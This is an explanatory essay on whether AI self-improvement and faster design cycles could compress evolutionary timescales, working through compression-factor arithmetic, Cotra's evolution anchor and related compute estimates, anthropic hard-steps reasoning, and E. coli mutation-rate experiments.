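# Could faster design cycles compress evolutionary timescales for AI capabilities?

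## What the claim says and how to measure it

Biological evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human intelligence. Engineers improve AI systems in rounds that last from minutes to months, and AI systems now do part of that engineering themselves. Some writers conclude that AI systems which design, test and improve their own successors could make changes as large as evolution's in a few years or less. The idea is old and fairly simple, but it is harder to quantify because that requires a way to compare a generation of animals with a round of engineering.

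### Evolution, design and self-improvement

Evolution by natural selection depends on variation, selection and inheritance. Offspring differ a little from their parents, in part because of random mutations in their DNA. Some of these differences affect how many offspring an animal leaves, which biologists call its fitness. Because offspring inherit their parents' genes, they tend to share the traits that made their parents successful. Helpful variants therefore become more common over generations, and small changes can add up to eyes, wings and brains. How fast a variant spreads depends on selection pressure, which is the size of the reproductive advantage that better versions have. Evolution can also happen without DNA or living things. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), it requires only information that can replicate and a source of variation that affects how successfully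 it replicates.

Iterative design works in much the same way. A team proposes some changes to a product, tests them, keeps the ones that work and starts again from there. Each round is a cycle, the counterpart of a biological generation. An evaluator takes the place of survival. It is whatever scores the candidates, whether a test suite, a simulation, an experiment, a human judge or the real world. A design's fitness is the score, or the resources, that determine whether anyone continues it.

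The bigger difference is in the variation. Engineers make a change because they expect it to help (directed variation), while mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. Engineered changes can also be far larger. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) contrasts mutations, which are small, random and roughly reversible, with AI-designed descendants that may have little in common with their parents after one generation.

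*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version then carries out the next round. AI systems can do this to different degrees. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reported in June 2026 that no AI system could yet design and build its own successor without significant human involvement, although AI already wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code at Anthropic.

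### Where the claim comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His two-sentence argument doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last or how long it would take to build, and both would have to be favourable for an explosion to occur.

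Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, came closer to explaining why evolution might speed up. They expected that within fifty to a hundred years humans would create artificial organisms, in computers or in living cells, that would reproduce and evolve beyond their first design. They thought this evolution would be extremely rapid because conscious design would replace random guessing and because organisms would pass on improvements acquired during their lifetimes. Wild animals do not pass these on through their genes, so a parent's trained muscles and learned knowledge do not appear in its newborn young. Passing on acquired improvements is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Lamarck, who held that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. In Farmer and Belin's version, the giraffe decides that longer necks would be useful and uses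 genetic engineering to produce them.

Farmer and Belin's evidence was human culture, through which people pass on what they have learned. They observed that culture took humans to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years, a very short time by biological standards. This is decent evidence that inherited learning is fast, but weaker evidence about redesigning minds, because culture did not redesign the brains it worked on. Farmer and Belin thought that the human brain limited how far culture could go. They also named an obstacle to their forecast. Genes act jointly, so the effect of altering one is very hard to predict, and a designer who cannot predict what a change will do loses much of the advantage over random mutation. They saw a similar gap in understanding on the software side.

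In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge observed that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because they can test something only by doing it in the world and seeing who survives. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He added that speed alone would not be enough. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?", though he allowed that the answer might be different if the dog's mind were also cleverly rewired.

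Biologists took up the argument again in 2026. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* announced a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who repeat both of Farmer and Belin's reasons: evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits, and could improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious damage. That argument concerns what to do under uncertainty and doesn't settle how fast AI systems would evolve.

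### Repeating evolution's work, or extending it

"Compressing evolutionary time" can mean repetition, which is going from a simple starting point to roughly human-level ability in far less time than evolution took. It can also mean extension, which is going beyond human level through changes as large as the ones evolution made, again in far less time.

Both repetition and extension appear in one passage of an earlier essay, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). For repetition, Good reasoned that because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then probably be possible at many times the expense, and one equal to a baby Newton for a small percentage more. In the extension, people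 would educate the machine, explain to it how it was built and set it to work on a larger and much more economical successor, and science would develop explosively. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

Success at repetition is only modest evidence that extension will succeed, though it is easy to infer one from the other, as Good did. Anyone repeating evolution's work knows that the result is possible and can study finished examples. An AI system can learn from what humans have written, which spares it much of the search that first produced writers. There are no such examples of the next step, so a process might reach human level very fast by learning from humans and then slow down. Vinge's comparison between humans and other animals is a claim about extension, and it needs its own support.

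### Distance, gain and cycle length

Either reading can go into the same accounts. Suppose there is some measure of ability, and a line of successive designs has a certain distance to cover on it. Dividing the distance by the gain per cycle gives the number of cycles, and multiplying by the length of a cycle gives the time:

time = (distance / gain kept per cycle) × cycle length

The gain has to be one that the process keeps. An improvement that one cycle finds and the next one loses shortens nothing.

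The compression factor is the time evolution took for a change divided by the time a design process takes for a comparable one. The distance is the same for both, so it cancels:

compression factor = (gain per design cycle / gain per generation) × (length of a generation / length of a design cycle)

Farmer and Belin's two reasons, well-aimed changes and inherited learning, both raise the first ratio because they make each cycle achieve more. Vinge's faster simulations raise the second. In his example of a dog's mind run at high speed, the second ratio is enormous, but no number of cycles is enough because none of them brings the dog closer to human insight. Good argues that the ratios change over time, because each improved machine is better at improving machines.

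For example, the human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly 7 million years ago. At roughly 25 years per generation, that is 280,000 generations. Compressing them into one year means a compression factor of 7 million, and there are many ways to reach it.

| Gain per design cycle, in average generations | Cycles needed | Longest cycle that fits the work into one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280,000 | just under 2 minutes |
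| 100 | 2,800 | about 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 280 | about 31 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 | about 13 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | about 4 months |

If a design cycle achieves no more than an average generation did, then 280,000 cycles must run in a row, each taking less than two minutes to propose changes, build and test the candidates, and choose among them. Relying on speed alone is therefore close to absurd, at least for any product that takes hours to build and test. If each cycle achieves a thousand times as much, 280 cycles of about 31 hours are enough. Larger gains allow a more ordinary timetable, but a laboratory that releases a new model every four months would need each model to be worth 100,000 generations, or 2.5 million years of human evolution.

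These calculations assume that the gains do not shrink. An average gain is good enough for evolution, because the whole process is over and its length is known. A design process is still under way, so multiplying its early gains by a number of future cycles is extrapolation, and small changes in the gain greatly affect the result. Suppose the work would take 280 cycles at a constant gain. If each cycle instead gains 1 per cent less than the one before, the total can never exceed 100 times the first gain, and the process stalls a little over a third of the way to its goal. If the gains shrink by only 0.1 per cent a cycle, the process reaches its goal after 329 cycles, about two months late. If they grow by 1 per cent a cycle, as Good's reasoning would suggest, it needs only 135 cycles and takes less than six months. A change of 1 per cent per cycle in either direction can therefore determine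 whether the work takes half a year or never finishes, and a change that small is well below what anyone could measure from the first few cycles.

In a note printed with Good's 1962 essay, an editor raised the possibility that gains would shrink because some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress on them.

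Design cycles also don't always produce gains. In Harris's mathematical model, AI programs design their successors and humans decide which ones get computing resources, yet fitness may not rise over time. If each program produces exactly one successor, for example, there are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can follow any course, including a decline towards zero. Harris proves that fitness does approach the highest reachable value if it has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself. The second condition prevents good designs from being lost. Even then, the proof sets no limit on how many cycles this takes.

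### Why a million years is a poor unit

The other assumption is that evolution and AI development share a common measure of progress, and this is the least precise part of the claim. Years are a poor measure because evolution does not proceed at a constant rate. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body plan for hundreds of millions of years, while breeders made most modern varieties of dog within a couple of centuries. Saying that an AI system has made "a million years of evolution" worth of progress therefore doesn't specify how much it has improved. Evolution can also remove abilities, as it did when fish living in dark caves lost their eyes, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring.

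Change was also uneven across the 280,000 generations in the example. The "gain of an average generation" is the whole difference between humans and the common ancestor divided by 280,000, and nothing suggests that each generation contributed equally. Much of the change, such as that in hips, feet, skin and teeth, had little to do with intelligence. Farmer and Belin's fifty thousand years of culture make up less than one per cent of the 7 million years, yet they include nearly everything people have in mind when they say that humans can do things chimpanzees cannot.

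Good's lizard example shows that the time evolution took to produce an ability is a misleading measure of how hard that ability is to engineer. Good inferred from the small share of evolutionary time spent in human form that most of the difficulty must lie in getting as far as a lizard. Yet he noted in the same essay that computers could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, while a small lizard cannot play draughts at all. The machines of 1962 could do something that evolution produced very late, without first matching a lizard's other abilities.

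Biologists measure the rate of evolution by how fast a trait changes. One unit, the darwin, is a change by a factor of about 2.7 per million years in a measurement such as tooth length. A compression factor for AI similarly requires an ability that changed over a known period of evolution, and a test of that ability that an AI system can take before and after a known number of design cycles.

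## How much searching biological evolution did

The most literal way to compress evolution would be to rerun it on a computer, with simulated animals that live and breed far faster than real ones. This wouldn't require anyone to understand intelligence, since natural selection involves no understanding either. The obstacle is the amount of computation. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, and write FLOP/s for the number per second. The numbers are so large that researchers disagree about orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

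Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. They were responding to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. The loose form of this argument is that evolution's success shows the problem can't be terribly hard, whatever method engineers use. The strict form is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search, and only this form has a computing requirement that can be calculated.

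### Replaying a billion years in one year

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals, because most of the work in testing a simulated animal would probably go into simulating its brain. They start with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. They assume each has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, which is generous because many small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans add very little to this total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

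The next step is to estimate the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Finally, fitting a billion years into one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than life, so the total rate of computation is 10^25 neurons × the computation per neuron per second × 10^9.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the one-year replay |
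|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many separate parts | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low, since even the neuron models that need the least computation bring the total to 10^34. Counting the reduction from abstract models twice would produce their figure, though they don't show their working. The error doesn't undermine their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, a century would be barely enough to reach 10^31, while 10^34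 would take about 120 years and 10^44 nearly 190.

The speed of a rerun is also limited by how quickly steps can run in sequence, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Simulating a billion years in one year leaves one nanosecond for each simulated second, about three ticks of a modern processor's clock. Neurons change over milliseconds, so a faithful simulation needs roughly a thousand sequential steps per simulated second. Extra chips don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Even if every step took a single nanosecond, which is very optimistic, simulating a billion years would take a thousand years. A one-year rerun would therefore have to shorten the animals' lives as well as speed them up, for instance by testing each brain on a few brief tasks.

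### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast of when developers could afford to train an AI system with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated the computation required from several biological quantities. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal nervous systems have ever performed.

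Her derivation, quoted by Sempere in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, multiplies a length of time by a rate. Nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For the rate she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and she supposes that each performs 10^4 FLOP/s, which makes 10^25 FLOP/s altogether. Today's seven billion or so humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, add about as much again, but for most of the period there were no humans. The anchor is therefore

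10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates, so multiplying them by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives totals of 3 × 10^41 FLOP for their corrected lower end and 3 × 10^51 FLOP for their upper end. The two ends differ only in how finely the simulation models a neuron. The lower total is very close to Cotra's, considering that Shulman and Bostrom counted insects and she counted worms.

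The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's total is 2 × 10^14 times larger, and the animals in her calculation would perform as much computation as the Grok 4 run in 50 seconds. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, training runs would reach Cotra's total in about 20 years, or 18 to 24 across the range. Larger runs have probably taken place since Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives an unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Starting from that figure would shorten the projection by about seven months.

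Twenty years is a somewhat risky extrapolation, because training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Developers have made up some of the difference by running training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI's *Longest training run* suggests that longer runs could stop helping around 2027. Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips, but only until they have most of them. If training compute then grows no faster than chip sales, the wait is about 36 years. An earlier forum discussion of Bostrom's work, *Superintelligence reading group 3*, extrapolated hardware progress alone and expected the gap to shrink by only about five orders of magnitude in 35 years, compared with 24 under the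 fivefold trend.

### What a rerun would cost beyond the neurons

Sempere objects that Cotra counts the computation inside animals but not the computation needed to simulate an environment for their neurons to respond to. His examples of possible environments range from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a detailed atmosphere.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the compute needed to run such examples for a billion years. Minecraft would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere 4 × 10^29, both tiny fractions of Cotra's 10^41. However, these figures cover a single world shared by all 10^21 animals, and neither example is detailed enough to give each animal food, rivals and predators. If every animal needed its own Minecraft, the total would be 5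 × 10^48 FLOP, more than ten million times Cotra's figure. The objection could therefore barely change her estimate or raise it by many orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail a mind needs in order to evolve, which nobody knows.

Jennifer Lin, one of the critics whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, adds that the animals need simulated bodies, and that evolution searched a much wider range of brain designs than current neural networks allow. The blogger Meandering Moose estimated that simulating the whole process atom by atom would take 10^60 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anything like this is necessary, because an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. They rule out avoiding the physics simulation by putting the evolving minds in robots. Robots operate in real time,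 so repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

Another approach starts from sunlight instead of neurons. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and erasing one bit of information takes a physical minimum of energy called the Landauer limit. Ege Erdil, another of the critics, used these to calculate the most computation that sunlight could have powered. He then made rough reductions to account for real systems using far more energy than the limit and most sunlight never powering an organism, and got 10^45 FLOP for a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human body and then of the human brain, and got upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

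The "bound" of 6 × 10^40 FLOP depends on more than the energy available from sunlight. A billion years of absorbed sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that performs Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts could turn that energy into 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Getting down to 6 × 10^40 requires a further assumption, such as that only about one part in three million of the sunlight powered any computation. That might be a reasonable guess, but it is not a law of physics. Simulating a process can also take more energy than the process itself used, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out.

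An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training AI, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts. At that efficiency, rerunning evolution with 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as all the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 18,000 years. Extending the fivefold trend for two decades therefore assumes that chips will become vastly more efficient.

### Work that engineers could skip

The corrections in the other direction may be larger, because most of evolution's selection went into traits other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites, and the molecules that supply cells with energy, which engineers can replace with an electricity supply. Even where intelligence helped, its disadvantages often outweighed its benefits, since a bigger brain burns more energy and takes longer to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will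 soon be eaten.

Natural selection also searches wastefully. The same lethal mutations keep arising, and lineages get stuck with designs that no small change can improve. An animal with a slightly better brain may also drown by chance before it breeds, and the improvement is lost. An engineer could test the same brain many times and average the results, or set a series of gradually harder tests so that small improvements are always rewarded.

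Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether all this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, those savings leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The first is far out of reach and a laptop could do the last in a few hours, so the range is too wide to support a forecast. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra assumed that better software could eventually cut the evolution anchor to 0.001 per cent of its 2020 level, a saving of five orders of magnitude.

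Here is how long the wait would be for each total, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the rerun has to include | Total FLOP | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's anchor after her maximum software savings | 10^36 | 13 | 23 |
| Cotra's anchor | 10^41 | 20 | 36 |
| Erdil's sunlight estimate | 10^45 | 26 | 46 |
| A Minecraft-sized world for every animal | 5 × 10^48 | 31 | 55 |
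| Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | 35 | 62 |
| Every atom | 10^60 | 48 | 84 |

The first and last totals differ by a factor of 10^24, yet in the fivefold column they are only 35 years apart. With steady exponential growth, almost any amount of computation looks reachable within a lifetime. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Nostalgebraist similarly objected to Cotra's whole forecast because if computing power keeps growing indefinitely, it will eventually be enough for anything, including a simulation of evolution.

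### Starting from human text

AI developers have not had to rerun evolution so far. They train language models mainly by having them predict text that people wrote, and then train them further on particular tasks. The writers had brains that evolution had already produced, and they used arithmetic, grammar, law and programming languages that earlier generations had worked out. Developers can therefore train a model to predict a correct proof without first evolving a creature that can invent proofs. Reading stored text also takes almost no computation compared with running the model, so the objection about simulated worlds mostly doesn't apply.

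This helps to explain a mismatch that Ahuja and Schmidt noticed. They cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which the animals in Cotra's calculation would perform in about two seconds. GPT-4 could write working computer programs, but the anchor, taken at face value, suggests that a model trained with that much computation should be able to do about as much as a second or two of worm evolution could produce.

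Human data can't be the whole explanation, because the training methods also search more efficiently than natural selection, but the two effects are hard to separate. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, and it beat an earlier version that had started from human games. So AI can sometimes learn without human examples, at least where the rules are exact and a computer can tell who won, but few of the abilities that people most want from AI meet those conditions.

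Any claim about compressed time has to account for the head start. If a company trains a model in four months and the model reasons about as well as an educated adult, dividing hundreds of millions of years by four months overstates the compression, because the model began with the products of those years and spent the four months mostly copying them. The head start helps far more with repeating what evolution produced than with extending it, since an extension has no finished examples to copy.

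### Whether Earth was lucky

All of these totals cover only one planet, where evolution succeeded in producing human-level intelligence. If evolution fails on most planets, a rerun would probably fail too, and a realistic total would have to include the failed attempts. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened nearly everywhere. Because only the successes have observers (an observation selection effect), the fact that humans evolved doesn't by itself show that evolving them was easy.

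One way around the problem is to look at traits that observers did not need. Bats and dolphins use echolocation, but humans could have existed even if no animal had evolved it. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like Earth. Finding it here multiplies the odds of the second possibility relative to the first by 100. Intelligence in other animal lineages is the same kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. When separate lineages evolve the same ability, which biologists call convergent evolution, that ability is unlikely to have required extraordinary luck.

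This is good evidence about getting from a worm to a crow, but weaker evidence about the steps before and after that. Every clever animal inherited its neurons from shared ancestors, so the origin of neurons could have been a fluke. Shulman adds in a set of slides that the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and that the step from crow or chimpanzee to human could still be hard. No other living species has taken that last step, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because humans have occupied the niche since they got there and may be keeping other species out.

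The other evidence is when humans appeared. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence is unrelated to how long a planet lasts, so it would be a coincidence if the two were about equal. If evolution typically needed far less time, humans should have appeared early in Earth's history, but they appeared late. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet lasts, and that it evolved sooner on Earth by luck.

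His model also limits how many improbable steps there are likely to have been. Suppose that intelligence required several "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing n of them in time t is proportional to t^n, so the more steps there are, the closer to the deadline the few successful planets tend to finish. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of some 5.5 billion, so humans appeared after 80 per cent of the time had gone. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would finish this early or earlier. With 20 steps it would be about 1 per cent, and with 100 practically none. Humans' arrival time therefore fits a handful of extremely improbable steps but not hundreds. In this model, more than one of them is also very unlikely to have happened in the last 6 million years,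 since humans and chimpanzees separated.

We can infer little about how hard each evolutionary step was from how long it took. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to five locks that must be picked by trial and error within an hour, when you hear only about the people who succeed. Even a lock that would usually take a million years appears to have taken them 15 or 20 minutes, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time.

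This reasoning treats people as a random sample of the observers who exist, which philosophers call the Self-Sampling Assumption. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, under which your own existence is evidence that many observers exist. That principle practically rules out the one-in-10^1000 scenario, because far more observers would exist if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may find this objectionable, because it draws such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. People who accept the principle can also become virtually certain that there are infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave the idea any chance.

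Erdil estimated that bad luck of this kind would add at most six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor, raising it to 10^47 FLOP. That seems small, given that he used a model of Hanson's in which an advanced, expanding civilisation arises on only one in 10^20 planets. The t^n rule helps explain why. With six hard steps, one planet given about 2,000 times as long has roughly the same chance of success as 10^20 planets. With three, it would need about five million times as long. Erdil also argued that the correction could be zero if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last 10 million years, since the hard steps should be much further apart than that.

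### What these figures can bound

Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast and treated it as a soft upper bound. It works as a bound only if engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, in an environment that takes little compute to run, and without needing any luck evolution had on Earth. The first condition is easy to believe, and the other two are open questions. Her forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this mostly to software. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient a year, and the actual figure was closer to 200 per cent. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error, since dropping the more extreme anchors barely changes the forecast.

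Ahuja and Schmidt also doubt that FLOP is a sensible unit for what evolution did. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because new ideas change how much computation a task needs, so a total based on old methods is a poor guide to what the next one will need. No breakthrough of that kind seems to have arrived so far, but the evolutionary record can't rule one out, because it sets no lower bound on the computation required. A way to build human-level intelligence with 10^27 FLOP would be consistent with that record.

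The calculations suggest that replaying evolution's search is infeasible for now. The search is at least 14 orders of magnitude larger than any published training run unless enormous savings are possible, and a faithful replay would be too slow even with unlimited chips. To match evolution's progress within a few years, AI would therefore have to use far fewer trials, each much better chosen than a random mutation.

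## Variation: how many changes are tried and how well they are aimed

Experiments with bacteria suggest that trying more changes at once does little to offset the apparent disadvantage of having far fewer trials than evolution. Microbiologists can raise a strain's mutation rate by breaking its DNA-repair genes, then watch it evolve for thousands of generations. Large increases in the mutation rate have led to small increases in how fast the bacteria evolved, and sometimes none.

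### Why more mutations give so little

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered four strains of this gut bacterium whose mutation rates differed by up to 139-fold. They evolved eight populations of each strain for about 3,000 generations and measured how much faster the bacteria grew than their ancestors.

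| Mutation rate of the strain | Growth-rate gain by generation 1,000 | Growth-rate gain by generation 3,000 | New mutations carried by most of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | none | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Third | 0.40 | 1.1 | 12 |
| Highest | 0.57 | 0.6 | 68 |

The extra mutations helped early on. After 1,000 generations, the populations with the highest mutation rate were well ahead, while those with the lowest had gained nothing. The highest-rate populations then stopped improving, and some lost most of their gains. The final gains have margins of error of about 0.2, so the highest and lowest rates finished roughly level. The third strain started much less fit than the others, so part of its gain may be recovery.

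Above a certain mutation rate, called the error threshold, harmful mutations destroy good genomes faster than selection can spread them. If the best genome leaves 1.01 offspring for each one its rivals leave, but 2 per cent of its offspring carry a new harmful mutation, it leaves only 1.01 × 0.98 = 0.99 intact copies and becomes rarer despite its advantage. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that a search above the threshold is effectively random. Software developers can avoid this by keeping an exact copy of their best version, which is also how Harris's model prevents the loss of good designs.

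Helpful mutations can also hinder each other, an effect called clonal interference. Bacteria mostly reproduce by dividing, so each one inherits its whole genome from a single parent. If two helpful mutations arise in separate lines, no descendant can inherit both, and the lines compete until at least one of the mutations disappears.

Desai and Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, calculated how much it slows evolution. When helpful mutations are rare, each one spreads through the population before the next appears, and the speed of evolution is

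v = N U s²

- v is the rise in average fitness per generation.
- N is the number of individuals.
- U is the chance that an individual acquires a new helpful mutation in one generation.
- s is the advantage that each helpful mutation gives, so s = 0.01 means about 1 per cent faster growth.

The population produces N × U helpful mutations per generation. Only a fraction of about s survive the first few generations, when a mutant line is so small that bad luck can wipe it out, and each survivor adds s to fitness. Twice as many individuals therefore means twice the speed. In a large population, where many helpful mutations spread at once, the formula becomes

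v ≈ s² [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / ln²(s/U)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It holds when 2 ln(Ns) is more than about twice ln(s/U). The calculation also assumes that every helpful mutation gives the same advantage whatever other mutations are present, and it ignores harmful ones.

| Change to the example | N | U | s | Fitness gain per generation | Speed relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
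| None | 10^6 | 10^-5 | 0.01 | 2.4 × 10^-5 | 1 |
| 1,000 times the population | 10^9 | 10^-5 | 0.01 | 5.3 × 10^-5 | 2.2 |
| 10 times as many helpful mutations | 10^6 | 10^-4 | 0.01 | 6.5 × 10^-5 | 2.7 |
| Twice the advantage per mutation | 10^6 | 10^-5 | 0.02 | 8.5 × 10^-5 | 3.5 |

Increasing the population a thousandfold only about doubles the speed of evolution, while doubling the size of each improvement makes it 3.5 times faster. The extra individuals add so little because nearly all of their mutations occur outside the few leading lines, which are already several helpful mutations ahead of the average and whose descendants will replace everyone else. A helpful mutation in an average bacterium is therefore almost certain to vanish. In the first row, about 40 helpful mutations survive the early risk of being lost by chance for every step that the population takes. With a billion individuals,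 the number is about 19,000.

In this example, the rare-mutation formula starts to fail at around 20,000 individuals. A team that can try only a few dozen candidates per cycle is more like a small population, because it rarely has more good changes than it can use. Engineers can also partly remedy clonal interference by merging two improvements into one design, as sexual reproduction does in animals and plants. This works only if the two improvements are compatible.

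### Thirty years of *E. coli*

Richard Lenski began the longest-running test of these ideas in 1988, with twelve populations of *E. coli* in identical flasks. Every day, his laboratory moves a small sample of each population to fresh medium. This allows about 6.6 generations a day, so 60,000 generations took roughly 25 years. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 growth competitions, run to measure how much nine of the populations improved between generations 40,000 and 60,000.

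Three of the nine populations had evolved much higher mutation rates. They gained an average of 5.9 per cent in fitness, compared with 4.7 per cent for the other six. This small difference could be due to chance, since one of the three gained less than four of the six did. Lenski and colleagues report that the high-mutation populations did gain extra fitness over the experiment as a whole, but far less than in proportion to their higher mutation rates.

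In an earlier experiment from Lenski's group, *Diminishing Returns from Mutation Supply Rate in Asexual Populations* (1999), de Visser and colleagues varied the supply of mutations by changing both population size and mutation rate, and let *E. coli* evolve for 1,000 generations. Adaptation did not speed up in proportion to the number of mutations, which they attributed to clonal interference. A smaller study, *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli*, found a similar result using a different measure. A strain with a broken repair gene improved faster than the normal strain at first, but after 800 generations it grew 2.45 times as fast as its ancestor, compared with 2.29 times for the normal strain.

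Lenski's populations also improved more and more slowly. The curve that best fits their first 50,000 generations is

fitness = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.095

where t is the number of generations and the ancestor's fitness is 1. On this curve, fitness rises by 46 per cent in the first 10,000 generations and takes the next 50,000 to add another 27 percentage points. One reason is that a helpful mutation tends to add less to a bacterium that is already fit. The curve has no ceiling, so progress need never stop, but a constant gain per generation would be a bad assumption for these bacteria.

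### When partial progress counts

The number of trials a search needs depends heavily on whether the searcher can recognise a partly correct answer. If a combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and reveals nothing until every letter is right, opening it at one random guess per second would take about 10^25 years on average. If each correct letter clicks into place and stays there, guessing the remaining letters at the same rate would take under two minutes on average.

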